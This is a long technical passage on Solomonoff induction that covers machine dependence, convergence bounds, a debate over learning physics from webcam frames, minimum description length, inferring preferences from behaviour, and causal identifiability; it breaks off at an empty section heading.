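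Müller tried to derive a standard of naturalness from the machines themselves. U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading a single bit, whereas U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. If unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general, a random process should rarely arrive at them. Müller's process starts with any universal machine and fixes its first input bit at random, which leaves a machine that reads the rest of the input. If this new machine is not universal, the process fixes the bit the other way. It then repeats the step on the new machine. If the process spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights, and averaging the machines' priors with these weights would give one prior for everybody.

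The process has no such stable shares. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines, each of which turns into the next with a probability that approaches 1 so quickly that the process may follow the series forever. He compares this to a computer virus, since each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but systematically renaming the output strings of such a set produces another set that is just as good and generally has different probabilities. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail because of this ambiguity. His theorems cover only his own process, so the general claim rests on a plausible analogy. Young gives the claim some further support by showing that averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice.

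Choosing the machine by its results conflicts with the idea that a prior comes before observation. The known laws of physics probably fit into a fairly short Python program, but preferring Python for that reason would rely on laws that people learned from observation. Someone free to choose the machine this way could also pick one on which the shortest program predicts that a desk is about to turn into an elephant. For agents that act as well as predict, some choices of machine make almost any behaviour look optimal.

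Rathmanner and Hutter make the more practical suggestion of putting all existing scientific knowledge at the front of the sequence. The agent then never predicts from a short sequence, so the choice of machine matters much less. This seems sensible for an agent starting today, but it doesn't explain why the people who gathered that knowledge were right to reason as they did.

Simplicity may be an objective feature of the world that no particular machine captures and that intelligent beings everywhere would agree about. Programmers agree on which languages look natural, but this is weak evidence because their brains share an evolutionary history. This view would also leave M without the role its defenders give it. They define simplicity as description length, but we would have to recognise simplicity independently to choose the machine.

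### Whether simplicity does the work

Sterkenburg's main objection would stand even if everyone agreed on a machine. M's distinctive merit is that its predictions converge to the true ones for every computable hypothesis, and the proof uses only M's dominance. Suppose someone swaps the weights of "all zeros" and a hypothesis that takes a million bits to describe. The new prior ranks an extremely complicated hypothesis above one of the simplest, but all the weights remain positive, so dominance and convergence still hold. Because Solomonoff's and Levin's constructions are equivalent, the new prior is also the universal prior for some other machine.

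He also points out that description lengths and probability distributions correspond to each other. Any prior w is a simplicity prior in a code that gives hypothesis i about log(1/w(i)) bits, so a hypothesis is simple only relative to a code, just as it is probable only relative to a distribution. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, summarise an earlier version of his argument, in which the supposed justification of Occam's razor reduces to assuming that the data's source is computable. That assumption gives no reason to think that simple sources are more common than complicated ones.

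Hutter's papers suggest the reply that dominance holds only up to a constant, and simplicity determines the constant's size. The bound on M's total prediction error is proportional to the description length of the true hypothesis, and no prior with a short program can improve on it by more than a constant. The exchanged prior gives "all zeros" a weight of only about 2^(-1,000,000). An agent that wants to avoid predicting much worse than any simple rival therefore has a good reason to choose weights close to 2^(-K).

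This gives simplicity a role, but a smaller one than its defenders usually claim. Hutter (2011) writes in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* that simple explanations are more likely to lead to correct predictions. For an agent that already holds the universal prior, this is true by construction. The insurance argument supports the prior without showing that the world is simple, and the added loss from using the prior is small only on a machine that other reasonable machines can imitate with short programs.

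The assumption that the world is computable is also open to question. Rathmanner and Hutter defend it by arguing that every scientific model follows precise rules, which a computer can carry out. But worlds that no computer could simulate still seem mathematically coherent. In one such world, each new bit is the one to which the universal prior, M, gives the lower probability, so M favors the wrong bit at every step. M gives these worlds zero weight from the start, which fits badly with Epicurus's advice to keep every consistent theory. An agent could apply M only to the share of its belief that goes to computable worlds, but it would then need another method for the rest.

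Sterkenburg considers a defence that assumes nothing about the world, modelled on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction will succeed if any method can. A predictor's loss is the sum of log(1/p) over all steps, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. By dominance, M's loss exceeds that of any computable predictor ν by at most K(ν) bits plus a constant on every sequence, including sequences no computer could produce. So M would do nearly as well as any method that could be programmed. The defence's weakness is that M isn't computable and so isn't one of those methods. Levin's larger class does contain M, but Sterkenburg doubts that semimeasures that a program can only approximate from below are a natural description of the possible ways to predict.

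## What the convergence theorem proves, and how much data it needs

The limit on M's extra log loss holds for every sequence. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable hypothesis μ produces the sequence, this limit makes M's predictions approach the true probabilities.

Write "past" for the observations before step t. The squared error at step t is

e_t = (M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))² + (M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²

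and E[e_t] is its average over the sequences that μ can produce, weighted by their probabilities. For every computable μ,

E[e_1] + E[e_2] + E[e_3] + … ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + a constant

The natural logarithm of 2, ln 2, is about 0.693. The constant depends on the universal machine but not on μ. Rathmanner and Hutter give the theorem in this form. Solomonoff's original bound, which Hutter quotes, is half as large because it counts only the error in the probability of a 0.

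Infinitely many non-negative numbers can have a finite sum only if they tend to zero. The errors therefore tend to zero with μ-probability one, a result called predictive convergence.

### The proof

Rearranging the dominance inequality, M(x) ≥ c · 2^(-K(μ)) · μ(x), and taking logarithms gives

log(μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ K(μ) + log(1/c)

The left-hand side is M's log loss on x minus μ's, so this is the limit on M's extra loss.

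The next step divides this total among the individual predictions. The probability of a sequence is the product of the predictions for its symbols, so the logarithm above is a sum with one term for each step. A single term can be negative, because M may happen to give the observed bit more probability than μ does. But the average of the term at step t, given the past, is

d_t = μ(0 | past) · log(μ(0 | past) / M(0 | past)) + μ(1 | past) · log(μ(1 | past) / M(1 | past))

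This quantity, the *relative entropy* of the two predictions, is never negative. It is the extra loss to expect at step t from using M instead of μ when μ is true. The sum of its averages, E[d_1] + E[d_2] + …, is at most K(μ) + log(1/c). The chain rule for relative entropy lets us split the total into these steps.

Finally, Pinsker's inequality implies that e_t ≤ d_t · ln 2, so the extra loss bounds the squared error. For example, if the true probability of a 1 is 0.5 and the agent says 0.75, the squared error is 0.125, while d_t is about 0.208 bits and d_t · ln 2 is about 0.144. Summing the inequality over all steps gives the theorem, with ln(1/c) as the constant. The argument still holds even though M loses probability at each step, because one can treat the lost probability as M's probability for a third symbol, to which μ gives probability 0, and apply the inequality to all three symbols.

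### A hypothesis of 1,000 bits

A 1,000-bit program is 125 bytes long, about the length of a sentence in plain text. If the true hypothesis has this description length, and we ignore the constant (which is zero for Levin's mixture), an agent that predicts with the mixture incurs at most 1,000 bits of extra log loss over all time. Its expected total squared error is at most 1,000 × 0.693, or 693.

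Each step with a squared error above 0.01 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 693/0.01, or about 69,300. For a binary sequence, a squared error of 0.01 means that the probability is wrong by about seven percentage points. At one observation per second, 69,300 steps take about 19 hours. These are upper bounds, and the agent may make far fewer errors of this size.

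The guarantee is simpler when μ is deterministic. Suppose the agent always guesses the bit it considers more probable. Whenever it guesses wrong, it had assigned the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so it incurs at least one bit of log loss. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses this argument to show that the number of wrong guesses cannot exceed the description length. Our agent therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes in an infinite sequence.

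With a random source, even an agent that knows μ keeps making mistakes, so it is the useful baseline for judging an agent that doesn't know μ. If the agent that knows μ makes a million mistakes, Leike's bound implies that the other makes at most about 76,000 more on average. The bound is this large mainly because it covers sources that behave almost like a fair coin, where a tiny error in the estimated probability can change the guess. If every true probability is at least 0.1 away from one half, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most 6,930, however long the sequence is.

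### When the errors come

The theorem limits the total error but doesn't determine when the errors occur. Suppose a program prints zeros for 2^100 steps and then repeats a patternless block of 900 bits forever. Its description length may well be around 1,000 bits. An agent watching the output would soon predict zeros with great confidence. It would make nearly all its serious mistakes after the change, which it couldn't have foreseen from any feasible amount of earlier observation.

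Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on the errors still to come after n observations. It uses a slightly different measure of error and replaces K(μ) with the description length of μ for a machine that already has the observations, plus K(n). In their example, the source repeats one complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The original bound allows a total error of 693,000, but once the agent has seen the image, a very short program can copy it, so the bound on the remaining errors is small. For the program that switches after 2^100 steps, a long run of zeros hardly lowers the bound. The agent can't use this bound to tell which situation it is in, because calculating it requires μ.

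M also approaches certainty slowly, even on the simplest sequences. Suppose that every observation so far has been a 1. The program "print n 1s and then a 0" is about K(n) bits long, so after n 1s, M still assigns a probability of roughly 2^(-K(n)), up to a constant factor, to the next observation being a 0. This probability does not fall steadily. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that it is higher after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, because a million is a simpler number.

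Leike describes M's convergence as fast, because the total number of mistakes is small, but also slow, because no computable function that falls to zero bounds the probability M still gives to a wrong next observation. To see why, take any such function f, and let n be the first number at which f(n) is below 2^(-k). A program can find n from k alone, so K(n) is at most about 2 log k plus a constant. The probability M gives to a wrong observation after n observations is therefore at least a constant times 1/k², which is far more than 2^(-k) when k is large. Such steps occur infinitely often, but they become very rare. Rathmanner and Hutter note that this probability is below 1/n at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

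An error that is small in absolute terms can also be large relative to the true probability. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses about a rare event. At step t, the true hypothesis gives the event probability 1/(2t³) and the rival gives it 1/(2t²). Both hypotheses give a positive probability to the event never happening, so if it never happens, the rival keeps a substantial share of the weight. With equal prior weights, the agent's probability for the event at step 1,000 is more than 400 times too high, and this factor grows without limit. The difference between the agent's probability and the true one still tends to zero, as the theorem requires. An agent could therefore predict very well by this measure and still badly misjudge the odds of a disaster that has not yet happened.

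### Merging of opinions

Solomonoff's bound concerns the next observation, but a result that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 covers the entire future. It requires that any event to which the agent gives probability zero also have probability zero under μ. An event is a set of infinite sequences, such as those in which 1s make up a third of the symbols in the long run. If the condition holds, then with μ-probability 1 the largest gap between the agent's probability and the true one, over all events, tends to zero as observations arrive. The result is known as *merging of opinions* because two people with different priors will come to agree if neither rules out anything the other thinks possible.

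Dominance ensures that M meets the condition for every computable μ. Rathmanner and Hutter apply the result to the claim that all ravens are black. If a computable source never produces a raven of another colour, the agent's probability that none will ever appear tends to 1. Unlike many statistical methods, this result doesn't require the ravens to be independent samples from a fixed population.

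Merging has no rate attached, however. It doesn't guarantee that the posterior weight gathers on μ, and it doesn't extend to questions about interventions.

### What "with probability 1" excludes

The convergence theorem holds with probability one, which still allows exceptions. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever. An agent using M would then become almost certain of heads, though the true probability would still be one half. This sequence has probability zero, but that doesn't make it impossible. Every infinite sequence of fair coin flips has probability zero, including the one that actually occurs.

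*Martin-Löf randomness* is a natural candidate for a test that identifies the sequences on which convergence is certain. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays below some fixed number for all its initial segments x. If μ is a fair coin, an endless run of heads fails, because each further head halves μ(x) while M(x) stays above a positive constant. The sequences that pass have total μ-probability 1 and look typical of μ by every effective statistical test.

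In 2003 Hutter left open whether M's predictions converge on every sequence that looks typical of μ. Leike reports that Tor Lattimore and Hutter have since shown that in general they do not. Together, the exceptions have probability zero under μ, so they pose no practical threat to an agent.

### When no computable hypothesis is true

Even if no computable hypothesis produces the data, M's log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor ν by at most K(ν) + log(1/c) bits. This difference is called *regret*. Sterkenburg shows that any Bayesian mixture's regret against a predictor with prior weight w is at most log(1/w).

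Suppose no computer could produce the sequence, but a 1,000-bit program guesses 90 per cent of its bits correctly and gives each guess probability 0.9. The program loses about 0.47 bits per step, or 469,000 bits over a million steps. M loses at most 1,000 bits more, or 470,000 bits, leaving aside the constant.

The bound compares M with other predictors, so it guarantees little if they all do badly. The extreme case is the sequence that always contradicts M's prediction. M loses at least one bit at every step of this sequence, so by the regret bound any computable ν loses at least n − K(ν) − log(1/c) bits in the first n steps. Assigning probability 1/2 to each bit loses exactly n bits, so no computable predictor can do much better than that on this sequence.

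M can still predict some other incomputable sources well. Suppose the probability that a coin lands heads is a number r that no program can calculate. After s heads in n flips, Laplace's rule assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. Its log loss exceeds that of someone who knows r by at most log(n + 1) bits, which is about 20 bits for a million flips. If Laplace's rule takes 200 bits to program, M's extra loss over those million flips is at most about 220 bits plus the constant.

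Leike uses a coin of this kind to distinguish good prediction from merging. M's predictions approach r, at least on average over time, but its probabilities for events in the infinite future don't merge with the true probabilities. M can give positive probability to at most countably many exact values for the long-run frequency of heads. There are uncountably many possible values of r, so for nearly all of them M gives probability zero to the frequency being exactly r, which is certain to happen.

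As Sterkenburg explains, M isn't guaranteed to converge on every sequence on which some computable predictor converges. Such a predictor can converge so slowly that its total loss is infinite, and low regret against it doesn't force M's errors to zero.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Solomonoff induction also comes up in a dispute about how much an agent could learn from very little data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Six weeks later people have about four million bits, which seem to form a picture of another world. A new picture arrives every ten years. People detect motion from the second picture and acceleration from the third. By the fifth, their best theory of the other world's physics predicts what arrives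 almost exactly.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the agent would be considering it directly. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. He accepts that there is a limit to what an agent can learn from data, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks Solomonoff induction shows how far away that limit is.

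In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal interprets the passage as a claim about deduction, in which the frames would make Newton's theory highly probable and general relativity reasonably so. Titotal grants that the first few frames would teach an agent a lot, perhaps including the existence of solid objects in three dimensions and the apple's constant acceleration, but argues that each later frame mostly repeats the last and adds little to what the agent has already deduced.

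More importantly, titotal argues, the frames don't contain the evidence that supports either theory of gravity. By titotal's estimate, two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10^(-12) newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple ten billion times as hard. On a webcam the apples fall side by side with no visible attraction. Newton's explanation of their fall requires an enormous unseen mass outside the picture, so an agent that knew nothing of the Earth could explain it more simply by supposing that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from precise astronomy, such as the slight bending of starlight near the Sun.

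Bayes' rule shows how much of each position is right. The posterior weight of a hypothesis ν is 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(x)/M(x). Since ν(x) is at most 1, the weight can reach one half only if M(x) is at most 2 · 2^(-K(ν)), so the agent's total log loss so far must be at least K(ν) − 1 bits. This is an exact form of Yudkowsky's limit, but it depends on how much the data surprised the agent rather than on how many bits the camera sent.

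By this standard, the agent doesn't lack bits. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits. Even if the agent could predict most of them, the rest could easily exceed the few thousand bits that basic laws of physics might take to write down. Yudkowsky is right that people tend to underestimate this limit. But a hypothesis that predicts the pixels must also describe the apple, the light and the camera, and the agent uses much of the surprise in the first frame to learn those details. Later frames add little surprise, because a short program can copy the previous frame and move the apple. This supports titotal's point about diminishing returns, and the video resembles Rathmanner and Hutter's repeated image.

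The comparison between Einstein and Newton counts more clearly against Yudkowsky. At webcam resolution the two theories predict practically the same pixels, so the frames barely change the odds between them. If the program based on general relativity is 100 bits longer, the odds against it are about 10^30 to 1 both before the first frame and after the third. An agent with the universal prior has general relativity "under direct consideration" only in the sense that it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before it sees any frames. titotal similarly observes that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equation without deducing it.

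titotal's case is weaker against a broader version of the claim, in which one detailed image favours simple physical laws over a patchwork of rules about pixels. Yudkowsky imagines searching through all universes with simple physics for those that contain the observations. A short set of laws that also explained why grass and apples exist might beat the patchwork. The reply's answer is that its own pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics software that included neither theory of gravity. This proves that such pictures can exist without relativity, but not that their graphics programs have shorter descriptions than a universe with simple laws. Nobody can calculate the description lengths that would decide the matter.

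The convergence theorem also leaves open how much the agent can learn by the third frame. For a scene that takes a million bits to describe, the bound allows a total squared error of up to 693,000, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned anything by then. The bound sets no minimum on the errors, so it doesn't rule out fast learning. The theorem covers only predictions of what the webcam shows, however accurate they eventually become. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between two balls in the 1790s, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. As titotal observes, nobody performs such an experiment by accident. The agent in Solomonoff's theorem can't perform one, because it can only watch.

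## When posterior weight settles on the true hypothesis

An agent that can only watch may still be able to work out which hypothesis produces its observations. That depends on how the true hypothesis μ fares against each rival ν. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of ν against μ after observations x are

w(ν | x) / w(μ | x) = 2^(K(μ) − K(ν)) · ν(x)/μ(x)

The power of 2 gives the prior odds, which never change. Evidence affects the odds between the two hypotheses only through the *likelihood ratio*, ν(x)/μ(x). The agent identifies the true hypothesis only if the combined odds of all its rivals fall to zero.

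### How the ratio behaves when μ is true

Leike gives an example in which the true coin shows a 1 two times in three and the rival coin shows a 1 one time in three. Each 0 doubles the likelihood ratio and each 1 halves it. If the ratio is now r, its expected value after the next toss is 1/3 × 2r + 2/3 × r/2, which is r again. For any ν, the expected value after the next symbol is

μ(0 | x) · ν(x0)/μ(x0) + μ(1 | x) · ν(x1)/μ(x1) = (ν(x0) + ν(x1))/μ(x) ≤ ν(x)/μ(x)

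(If μ assigns probability 0 to one of the symbols, that symbol's term disappears and the sum can only be smaller.) A non-negative quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is called a non-negative *supermartingale*. It converges to a finite limit with μ-probability 1.

The ratio can move far from 1 even though its expected value is constant. In Leike's example the logarithm of the ratio falls by an average of a third of a bit per toss, so after 300 tosses the ratio is typically around 2^(-100). The expected value stays at 1 only because of very rare sequences, full of 0s, on which the ratio is enormous.

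The probability that the likelihood ratio ν/μ of a rival ν to the true hypothesis μ ever reaches a number c is at most 1/c. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, use this fact to show that the probability of the rival's posterior weight ever catching up with the truth's is at most w(ν)/w(μ), the ratio of their prior weights. If the rival's description is 20 bits longer than the true one, this probability is less than one in a million. The bound is uninformative for a rival with a shorter description, because the ratio of prior weights is then greater than 1.

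The same reasoning applies to the whole mixture ξ, because ξ(x)/μ(x) is a weighted sum of likelihood ratios. The posterior weight of μ is w(μ) divided by this ratio, which has a finite limit, so the weight tends to a positive number. The chance that the weight ever falls to a thousandth of its prior value is at most one in a thousand. The agent is therefore very unlikely to come close to rejecting the true hypothesis, but this doesn't guarantee that it rejects all the others.

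### When the data eliminate a rival

If ν is a measure, meaning that it loses no probability, its likelihood ratio tends to zero with μ-probability 1 exactly when ν and μ are *mutually singular*. Two measures are mutually singular when some set of infinite sequences has probability 1 under μ and 0 under ν. Leike's two coins are an example. Either coin can produce any finite sequence, but the set of infinite sequences in which the long-run share of 1s is more than half has probability 1 under the true coin and 0 under the other. A semimeasure's ratio can also tend to zero because the semimeasure loses probability. For example, a copy of μ that loses 1 per cent of its remaining probability at every step has a ratio of 0.99^n after n steps.

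*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves a more general result that covers the surviving rivals. On almost every sequence that the true hypothesis μ produces, either the ratio of a rival ν's probability to μ's tends to zero or ν's predictions about the entire future merge with μ's. A rival can therefore keep its weight only if its predictions about all future observations converge to those of μ.

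If every rival were singular to μ, the posterior weight of μ would tend to 1, even with infinitely many rivals. The rivals far down the list have little prior weight in total, so their combined posterior weight is unlikely ever to become large relative to that of μ. The posterior weight of each of the finitely many others would tend to 0 as data accumulate.

But Levin's list always includes rivals that are not singular to μ. One is the average of μ and a fair coin, which describes data that come entirely from μ or entirely from the coin, with equal chance. It gives every sequence at least half the probability that μ does, and its program is only slightly longer than the program for μ. The posterior weight of μ alone therefore never tends to 1 under the universal prior. At best, the weight concentrates on a group of hypotheses whose predictions merge with those of μ.

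### Rivals with different long-run statistics

Suppose the true coin shows a 1 with probability 0.6 and takes 20 more bits to describe than a fair coin. The prior then favours the fair coin by about a million to one. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the true coin by 1.2, a gain of 0.263 bits, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.8, a loss of 0.322 bits. The average gain is 0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322, or about 0.029 bits per toss, so the odds become even after about 690 tosses. By then, chance has typically shifted the total by seven or eight bits, so a particular run may need a few hundred tosses more or fewer. After that, the odds in favour of the true coin double about every 34 tosses on average.

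The average gain per toss is the relative entropy of the two coins. For coins that are nearly fair, it is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between their probabilities. If the true probability were 0.51, making up the same 20 bits would take about 69,000 tosses.

Hutter explains that the law of large numbers guarantees that posterior weight settles on the true hypothesis when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The argument extends to *stationary ergodic* sources, whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any single long run, but essentially no further. Poland and Hutter give a simple example in which the weight does not settle on the truth. The true hypothesis, with prior weight 1/8, is "all 0s", and its rival gives a 1 at step t the probability 2^(-t). As the 0s continue, the probability the rival gives to the whole sequence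 falls through 1/2, 3/8 and 21/64 but never below about 0.29, while the true hypothesis always gives it probability 1. If the rival has the other 7/8 of the prior weight, the agent will always consider it at least twice as probable as the truth. The mistake soon has almost no effect on prediction, since by step 20 the rival gives a 1 less than one chance in a million.

Whether the agent can distinguish two hypotheses may also depend on luck. In another of Hutter's examples, if the first symbol is a 1, two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything that follows, but if it is a 0, they predict flips of differently biased coins. An agent that sees a 1 first can never tell them apart. Hutter adds that real processes can have such turning points, as when an asteroid impact changes the climate irreversibly.

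### Rivals that the data cannot touch, or cannot touch yet

Data can't change the odds between observationally equivalent hypotheses, which differ only in the programs that compute them. The difference matters to someone who reads a program as an account of how the world works. For example, one program might simulate a room and print what a camera in it records, while another also simulates a sealed cellar that never affects the picture. If the cellar adds 500 bits to the program, the odds against the longer program are 2^500 to 1, whether or not the cellar exists. Different causal graphs can also be observationally equivalent.

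A *late-change hypothesis* agrees with μ for the first n observations and then departs from it. Like the program that prints n 1s and then a 0, its description needs about K(n) more bits than μ's, so its odds relative to μ stay at roughly 2^(-K(n)) through those n observations. For a typical number near a trillion, K(n) is around 40 to 50 bits. Past sunrises fit the hypothesis that sunrises stop tonight as well as they fit the hypothesis that sunrises continue, so an agent that expects the sun to rise tomorrow is relying on its prior to favor the second.

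If the change is permanent and large enough, the two hypotheses are mutually singular and the data eventually distinguish them. But singularity is a property of infinite sequences and doesn't limit how long this takes, because n can be arbitrarily large. If the change is brief, the data may never settle which hypothesis is true. Suppose a rival to the fair-coin hypothesis differs from it only in giving toss 1,000 a 0.6 chance of a 1. The result of that toss multiplies the rival's odds by 1.2 or 0.8, and no later toss changes them.

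### Averaging over hypotheses or choosing one

Solomonoff's agent averages over all hypotheses, but scientists usually work with one at a time. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle formalises the choice of a single hypothesis. It selects the ν that minimises K(ν) + log(1/ν(x)), the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the number needed to encode the data using it. With prior weights 2^(-K(ν)), this hypothesis has the most posterior weight.

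Poland and Hutter prove that MDL's predictions also converge to the true ones, but with a much weaker error bound. Expected total squared error is at most ln(1/w(μ)) for an agent that averages over hypotheses, and at most 21/w(μ) for one that predicts with the hypothesis MDL selects. If the true hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the first bound is about 14 and the second is about 22 million.

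In one of their examples, an agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. The true one is "all 1s", and each of the others switches permanently from 1s to 0s at a different step between 1 and 1,023. The agent uses a version of MDL that compares the best hypothesis for a next 1 with the best hypothesis for a next 0. At each of the first 1,023 steps, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0, and it has as much weight as any hypothesis that predicts a 1. The agent therefore gives each symbol probability one half, and its squared errors add up to about 512. An agent that averages over the surviving hypotheses gives 0 a probability equal to that one hypothesis's share of the weight, so its squared errors add up to only about 1.3.

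The gap is sometimes less serious. Poland and Hutter also find a set of coins for which MDL's total error is of order 1/w(μ), but the error becomes small early and the total builds up over an extremely long time. They consider this tolerable in practice.

If all the hypotheses are mutually singular in the long run, MDL eventually selects the true one and stays with it. Otherwise it may keep switching. Poland and Hutter construct a rival to a fair coin whose likelihood ratio, with probability at least 3/4, converges to 3/4 while crossing that value infinitely often. With prior weights of 4/7 for the rival and 3/7 for the coin, 3/4 is the break-even point, so in that case the agent switches between them forever. Hutter proves that MDL's predictions about the whole future still merge with the true ones, because the hypotheses it goes on selecting come to predict the same things. An agent using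 MDL could therefore keep changing its hypothesis without its predictions getting worse.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) study equivalent hypotheses about people, using the case of an observer who wants to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p, which includes all of the person's reasoning skills and biases, turns R into a *policy* that specifies what the person does in each situation. They assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so further observation can't help. The observer must find the right pair (p, R) among all those that produce this policy.

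Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always output the observed policy. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket every week. They may want money and misjudge the odds, or they may enjoy the draw and reason well. They might even want to lose money and have a planner that works against their goals.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that several of the stranger pairs have descriptions about as short as possible, so a preference for short descriptions does not rule them out. One combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A short program can build either of these degenerate pairs from any pair that produces the policy, by computing the policy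 and then constructing the new pair from it. Each is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, where c is small in any programming language that can express these steps briefly. Reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour unchanged and changes the description length by at most c bits.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. In support, they argue that the true pair must specify the size of every bias in every situation. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and centuries of work have produced no simple rule for separating goals from mistakes.

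Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, replied that these arguments show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour itself. He suggested that the shortest program for a person's policy might work by applying their real planner to their real goals. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so the shortest program for a degenerate pair would then contain the true pair plus a wrapper, making the true pair the simplest. He didn't endorse this hypothesis, but thought the paper hadn't ruled it out. He also compared the problem to physics, where one can split the history of the world into laws and initial conditions in many ways. He argued that if simplicity couldn't distinguish a pair from its double reversal, it should also fail to distinguish a physical theory from a version with two changes that cancel out.

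Armstrong answered that physicists could solve their problem with unlimited data, including data about counterfactual worlds, but an observer who knows a person's whole policy still has to choose a pair of planner and reward function to explain it. He also argued that the true pair determines both the policy and a complicated record of the person's biases. Unless a short program can compute that record from the policy, the true pair must have a longer description than the policy alone.

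Kokotajlo identifies a real gap in the argument, but resolving it in his favour would not achieve much. Even if the true pair is the simplest, it is at most c bits shorter than the double reversal or either of the degenerate pairs described above. If c is 10, its odds against any one of them are at most about a thousand to one. Data normally overwhelm such a constant, but here no observation can improve the odds, and another reasonable programming language might reverse them.

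The choice of pair matters because different pairs imply different effects of interventions. In causal terms, the goal is a variable and the planner is the mechanism that turns it into behaviour. If someone gave the lottery player a different goal, a player with the planner that ignores its input would keep buying tickets exactly as before, while one with a more ordinary planner would probably behave differently. We can't tell from the observed policy which prediction is right.

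### When two agents share a hidden variable

Two agents that agree on every prediction may explain their observations with different hidden variables, or *latents*. John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are functions of the other's, so that a translation exists. Their answer uses two conditions that relate a latent to two parts of the data. The latent *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once its value is known, and it is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to determine its value. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

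Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, so she can calculate it from either of two parts, and Bob's latent mediates between those parts, so they are independent given its value. Alice's two calculations are then also independent given Bob's latent. But they always give the same answer, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Alice's latent is therefore fixed once Bob's is known, so it is a function of his. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for conditions that hold only approximately.

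For example, a coin shows a 1 with probability either 0.5 or 0.6, and the two parts of the data are its first and second million tosses. Alice's latent is the coin's bias. Given the bias, the two parts are independent, and either part reveals the bias almost with certainty, so her latent is very nearly natural. Bob's latent consists of the bias and the result of the first toss. His latent also mediates, so Alice's latent is a function of his. But the second million tosses don't reveal the first toss, so Bob's latent isn't redundant, and Alice's latent doesn't determine it.

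These conditions make identification less important for communication, since agents with different programs can still share a variable. But a translation only matches the values of one latent with those of another. If Alice describes some people as wanting to win and others as wanting to lose, and Bob reverses both the goals and the planners, their latents translate perfectly, but they still disagree about what everyone wants. A natural latent also doesn't have to be a cause. The frequency of 1s over a very long run of tosses meets the two conditions about as well as the coin's bias does, but it only summarises past tosses, whereas changing the bias would change later ones.

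## Whether a shorter description reveals the direction of cause

An engineer has a long log from a machine. Each entry records whether a valve was open (X = 1) and whether an alarm was on (Y = 1). The valve was open in half the entries. The alarm was on in 1/4 of the entries with the valve closed and in 7/8 of those with it open.

These figures fit a causal model in which opening the valve sets off the alarm, with mechanisms P(X=1) = 1/2 for the valve, and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 1/4 and P(Y=1 | X=1) = 7/8 for the alarm. They fit equally well a model in which the alarm opens the valve, with mechanisms P(Y=1) = 9/16 for the alarm, and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 1/7 and P(X=1 | Y=1) = 7/9 for the valve. High pressure, which nobody records, could also cause both. The three models give every log the same probability but imply different effects of interventions.

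| Causal model | Alarm on, among entries with the valve open | Alarm on, if someone opens the valve | Valve open, if someone turns on the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve causes alarm | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| Alarm causes valve | 7/8 | 9/16 | 7/9 |
| Pressure causes both | 7/8 | 9/16 | 1/2 |

Timestamps would help only partly. If the valve always opened before the alarm sounded, the alarm could not have caused the valve to open, but the pressure still could have.

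The odds formula implies that the odds between these models stay equal to the prior odds, however long the log gets. An agent that only reads the log can therefore favour the true model only if its prior already does, for instance because the true direction of cause has a shorter description.

### Graphs that imply the same independences

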